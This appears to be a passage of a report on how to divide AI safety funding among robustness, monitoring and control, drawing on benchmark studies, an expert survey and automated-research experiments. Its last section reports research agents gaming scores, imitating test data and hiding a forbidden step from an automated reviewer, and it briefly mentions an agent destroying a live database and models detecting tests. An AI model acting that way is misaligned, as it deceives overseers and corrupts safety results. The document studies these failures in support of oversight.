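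The models in the study are long out of date, and later work suggests that some of the correlations might not have lasted anyway. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. Models' knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though chance could explain the change. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the apparent trade-off disappeared among 18.

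Wang and colleagues also found that a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 on one benchmark, in which models sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell the records apart to some extent. A funder who used this score to judge progress in monitoring might reward a detector that labels every record unsafe.

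Recent reviews broadly support the claim that safety does not always improve in step with ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than growth in general ability would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says that a benchmark may reasonably rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

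Better benchmarks alone may not improve funding decisions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed people who develop safety benchmarks, and many didn't know how others used their benchmarks or whether anyone used them.

### Does safety research need more capable models?

Some researchers argue that they have to advance AI's abilities to study long-term safety problems, because weak models don't have those problems yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of safety work on existing models is neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable ones.

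Events since then mostly support the reply. In two cases, safety researchers made good use of abilities that would have arrived without them. Companies trained models to reason at length mainly to get better answers, and this made it possible to monitor written reasoning. Anthropic used language models to write training examples for its classifiers and to help search its old records.

Waiting has a drawback, though. Some problems, such as models recognising when someone is testing them, are hard to study before they appear. If dangerous systems follow soon after the first models with such a problem, researchers will have little time for work that has to proceed in steps. This is a good argument for giving safety researchers early access to the most capable models, but a much weaker one for having them build those models sooner, since that also brings forward the date by which they must finish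 their work.

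## Where research effort goes and where experts would put it

A funder estimating marginal returns can start by asking researchers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. (Joe O'Brien, the first author, is not the O'Brien who worked on filtering training data.) They listed 105 technical topics in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with first authors whose papers the team considered good examples of each topic. Fifty-three people, about one in ten, took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person chose the categories they knew and rated the topics in them, so the average topic got only about five ratings.

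The raters rated their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the topic's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on tractability, was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, then ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on both statements.

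| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 | 4th |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 | Joint 15th |
| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 | 51st |
| Robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 | Joint 65th |

Two neutral answers multiply to 9, and two answers of "agree" multiply to 16. The raters were therefore almost neutral about more work on small, hostile changes to inputs, and clearly favoured more work on monitoring agents and containing untrusted models.

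The scores measure how strongly raters agreed with a statement, though, not how much a topic would reduce the risk. A rater who is sure that a topic would cut the risk by a tenth might answer 5. A rater who thinks another topic has an even chance of halving the risk might answer 3, even though that topic would reduce it more on average. The threshold of 100 deaths is also far below a catastrophe, so a topic could score well because it would prevent many moderate accidents. Asking for "measurable" progress also favours research that produces measurements, and six of the ten highest-scoring topics are about evaluating dangerous abilities.

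### What nine raters can show, and what four can't

If one of the four people who rated control mechanisms had answered one point lower on both questions, the topic's score would have dropped from 17 to 15 and its rank from joint 15th to joint 27th. A funder shouldn't choose between two topics based on a two-point difference in score.

The rating for monitoring agents is more reliable. The published averages and variances imply that seven of the nine raters gave importance a 5, one a 4 and one a 3. For tractability, three gave a 5, five a 4 and one a 3, so nobody disagreed with either statement. If the nine were a random sample of experts, the usual 95% ranges would be about 4.1 to 5 for importance and 3.7 to 4.7 for tractability. Even the low ends of both ranges give a score of about 15.

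The 53 respondents weren't a random sample. They chose which categories to rate, and many had presumably built careers on the topics in them. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. This also somewhat weakens the finding that 52 of the 53 considered at least one topic both important and tractable.

The other three topics in the table all belong to the survey's "Robustness" category. Every topic in that category has exactly four ratings, so the same four people probably rated them all. Comparing these three topics with each other is therefore fairer than comparing them with monitoring, which a different group rated, because a harsh rater would have been harsh about all three. Still, four raters are very few. If each had chosen between control and jailbreak defence by tossing a coin, all four would have agreed one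 time in eight.

People who picked robustness as their expertise were lukewarm about its two most typical topics, which seems telling. However, one of them may have been a control researcher, because the survey's example paper for control mechanisms was Redwood Research's original work and the first invitations went to people who had written such papers.

### Where the survey's categories differ from the three fields

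Like control mechanisms, uncertainty quantification and defence against backdoors fit oddly under "Robustness". The 2021 roadmap placed uncertainty quantification under monitoring, as calibration, and defence against backdoors overlaps with the roadmap's search for hidden functions. The average score of all five topics in the category is 13.4, or 11.0 if only jailbreaks and perturbations count as robustness. Monitoring is spread across the categories for agents, evaluation, interpretability and hardware security.

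The survey covers limits on what a model can reach mainly under security, where the raters considered two topics important but less tractable. "Access control and interface hardening", which is largely about who can get at a model's weights, scored 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability, the widest gap in the survey. Preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. The raters were judging what $10 million could do in two years, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such topics need larger programmes over a longer time. A small foundation and a government could therefore reasonably fund different topics based on the same ratings.

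### What changed after 2022

In 2022, Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness the top rating for importance. The table lists some of these ratings next to the closest topics in the survey, but the topics match only loosely because the two lists divide the research differently.

| Topic in 2022 | Importance and tractability, out of 3 | Nearest topics in the 2025 survey | Scores, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
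| Adversarial robustness | 3 and 2 | Robustness to perturbations; defence against jailbreaks | 9.75; 12.19 |
| Calibration | 2 and 2 | Uncertainty quantification | 14.06 |
| Hidden functions | 3 and 2 | Defence against poisoning and backdoors; detecting latent abilities | 14.06; 18.59 |
| Transparency | 3 and 1 | Analysing features and circuits; validating interpretability methods | 10.86; 17.50 |
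| Honesty | 3 and 2 | Eliciting latent knowledge; evaluating deception and scheming | 13.81; 20.19 |

Adversarial robustness fell furthest. In each of the last three rows, the raters preferred testing for a problem, or testing the tools, to trying to understand or fix the model. The 2022 list has no counterpart to monitoring agents or controlling untrusted models. Language models were not yet doing much work as agents, so there was little to monitor.

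Some of the change must come from differences in the questions. The 2022 ratings were two authors' views of existential risk, with neglectedness scored separately. In the survey, neglectedness counts only indirectly, through the question of what *additional* money would achieve.

Later progress suggests that tractability ratings like the survey's go out of date quickly. The four raters were barely above neutral on whether $10 million would bring clear progress against jailbreaks, but the UK AI Security Institute found that some heavily defended systems had become much harder to break by the end of 2025. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because the companies may have spent far more than $10 million on their defences. The raters also doubted that harmful abilities could be limited during a model's initial training, which scored 10.08 with wide disagreement. A few months later, *Deep Ignorance*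 showed that filtering training data could do this cheaply for small models.

### Where people and money are

Figures on actual effort are incomplete and measure different things. Hendrycks's post reports that in 2022 a handful of people worked on making models averse to power. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000 citations, compared with more than 10,000 for a paper on adversarial robustness. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had put several tens of millions of dollars into transparency, but Hendrycks thought this had produced little.

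Delaney and colleagues counted companies' published papers only up to mid-2024, but there is a more recent estimate of staff. Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work every year, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people "in some sense" worked on what it calls iterative alignment, which is adjusting a trained model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its outputs. The teams that finish models at most AI companies do this work. The case for relying on it rests on several assumptions, including that models won't be good at deceiving people without practice and that training for desired behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

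The survey's raters saw little need for more work on learning from AI feedback, one of the standard techniques. It scored 8.68 and ranked 69th of 76, with ten people rating its importance and tractability. A method can be useful and still be a poor place for the next $10 million if companies already pay hundreds of people to work on it.

How much research goes into "control" depends on what the word means. If it means alignment, as in the Center for AI Safety's course, control was already one of the best-staffed parts of safety research in 2025. If it means keeping AI safe without having to trust it, the company papers up to mid-2024 included no work on it. The review puts iterative alignment, control, jailbreak safeguards and monitoring of written reasoning together under "black-box safety", so its headings don't settle which meaning applies.

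Arb Research says the reviewers for its map spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The map also excludes misuse, security and resilience, so it omits much of the work that this report's three fields depend on.

Philanthropic money is easier to trace. By 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do consequential tasks. Another of its calls for proposals, which closed in April 2025, offered $40 million across 21 topics, including experiments on models that pretend to have good aims. An even split would give each topic about $1.9 million, a fifth of the sum the survey asked about. Redwood Research's work on untrusted models also relied on several philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy.

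These sums are small beside company payrolls. If each of those 500 people cost an employer $300,000 a year, a guess that is probably low, the total would be $150 million a year, nearly four times the whole $40 million call. A foundation can therefore change the overall division of effort quite a lot by funding a topic that companies neglect, but very little by adding to iterative alignment.

None of these figures shows how money or staff are currently split among robustness, monitoring and control. Papers, citations, posts and grants can't be added together, and the company count is more than two years old. The evidence is enough to call a few topics "crowded" or "neglected", but not to give figures as precise as those for past spending in the previous section's invented example.

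### The 2026 Singapore priorities

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the research priorities from the second Singapore meeting, held in May 2026. They identified three areas where the past year's events had made research more urgent.

The contributors put misuse first, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. They want better prevention, mostly through robustness and monitoring, and better preparation for attacks that succeed. Second are open-weight models, which they place 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They call for safeguards that survive tampering and for pre-release tests that retrain a model for harmful use. The last area is AI that undermines oversight, for instance by recognising when it is being tested. This calls for new evaluations and for both alignment and control. The contributors also want ways to verify the AI systems that companies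 now use to oversee other AI, a problem that barely existed in 2022.

A companion document on agents recommends ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight. Each of these would have helped the company whose agent destroyed its live database.

The list is more useful for spotting omissions than for dividing a budget, because contributors agreed on what belongs on it but not on how to rank the items, and nearly every item draws on more than one of the three fields. The clearest addition relative to the 2025 survey is open-weight safety, which was not a separate topic there.

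### Moving money out of all three fields

The Singapore contributors also made resilience a separate pillar. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan went further in November 2026, arguing that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. More broadly, they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities grow.

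Resilience has a large advantage over any safeguard on a model because it works no matter which model caused the harm. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got help from a closed model, a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook. Robustness research on closed models doesn't stop a buyer who used the downloaded model, and monitoring doesn't detect him.

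But resilience helps only if people are still able to recover. In the extended risk equation, resilience raises the ability to cope, but that ability might be zero once people have lost control of a very capable system. The case for resilience is therefore much stronger for misuse and accidents than for a permanent loss of control.

Although safeguards and resilience compete for money, safeguards are more useful when resilience is also funded. The UK AI Security Institute describes safeguards on closed models as giving defenders time to prepare. Suppose that defenders need a year to prepare for a new kind of attack, and that open models gain the necessary ability six months after closed ones. If the defenders start as soon as a closed model shows the ability, they will be halfway through their preparations when open models gain it. Without funding to start, they will have made no progress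 by then, however good the safeguard was.

Another proposal is to spend more on policy advocacy, on the grounds that the main obstacle is often a lack of will. There is good evidence for this in some areas. The Singapore contributors judged the science of preventing AI-made child abuse material to be comparatively mature and saw adoption as the bottleneck. They also wrote that researchers had foreseen some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to get those mitigations adopted. FAR.AI compared jailbreak defences and attributed the gap between models to investment, not missing knowledge. Persuading the company with the most weakly defended model to use known defences would probably protect people more than improving the best-defended model.

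Advocacy is a gamble, but so is much research. Nobody has reliable numbers for comparing them, so the ones here are invented. If a $10 million campaign had a 5% chance of bringing in a rule that cut some risk by 20%, it would cut the risk by 1% on average. That is twice the reduction from a research grant certain to cut the risk by 0.5%, although the campaign would almost certainly look like a waste of money afterwards.

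The argument for advocacy is weakest where researchers have not yet developed a method that a government could require. A government can order companies to install classifiers, but it can't usefully order them to verify that a model more capable than its overseers has good aims, because nobody knows how. Advocates also need research to point to, such as a public ranking of how easily each company's model can be broken. The 2025 survey doesn't help choose between research and advocacy, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance.

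### Low risk for the wrong reasons

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. It also doubted that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

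Past spending on alignment, monitoring and control is hard to judge by results. If the models could not have caused a catastrophe anyway, a year without one is very little evidence that any of these defences work.

The protection that comes from models' limited abilities will also shrink as they improve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it tries, and the safeguards would stop half of its attempts. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the same safeguards leave a 25% chance. To get back to 0.5%, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of attempts.

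METR's finding is therefore a reason to invest in alignment, monitoring and control before AI systems gain these abilities. It is less useful for deciding how to divide the money among the three fields, and it covers misalignment at one company, not misuse. Limited abilities are less reassuring about misuse, because a person supplies the intent and some of the skill. The Singapore contributors note that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

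### What AI can now do for safety research

Some safety research has started to get much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small open models. These included robustness problems, such as giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in data, as well as deception, power-seeking and hiding uncertainty.

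For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed one of its own, wrote it up, and used it to train the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again. The agents could not see the test questions, copy behaviour from a stronger model, or use a method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

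On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would get 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent's method scored 0 unless it improved the model on every test.

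The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also improved results on another test that the agents did not know about, and selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to work on, the improvement did not carry over.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers tackled. The comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest score from so many attempts also overstates how good the best method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. And on three of the seven faults,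 no human idea that preserved general ability scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat there.

Chen and colleagues accept most of this and argue that the result supports dividing the work between people and agents. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them. This is attractive because agents cost less. Excluding the cost of chips, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so five agents running for 48 hours cost around $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

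Agents are much worse at deciding what is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in thirty. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

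Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time, but that figure applies to the easier cases. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in score, rated by people who felt confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. So people are also poor at judging research proposals on a first reading, which is another reason not to rely heavily on a survey in which four people rated a topic on their own.

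Together, the two studies suggest that human researchers should spend less time improving scores on good existing tests and more on problems that have none. Jailbreak resistance and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have plenty of tests. It is much harder to test whether a monitor would catch a model that is deliberately hiding from it, or whether a safety case is sound. Each of the three fields contains some work that agents can score and some that they can't. Robustness perhaps has the most work that agents can score, although a fixed test can't fully replace an attacker who adapts.

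Automated research also creates more work for monitoring and control. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The team excluded these runs, but could not exclude any cheating it failed to detect. At the same rate, a programme a hundred times as large would produce about 3,800 such runs, and if its monitors missed one in ten, about 380 would be recorded as genuine safety research.
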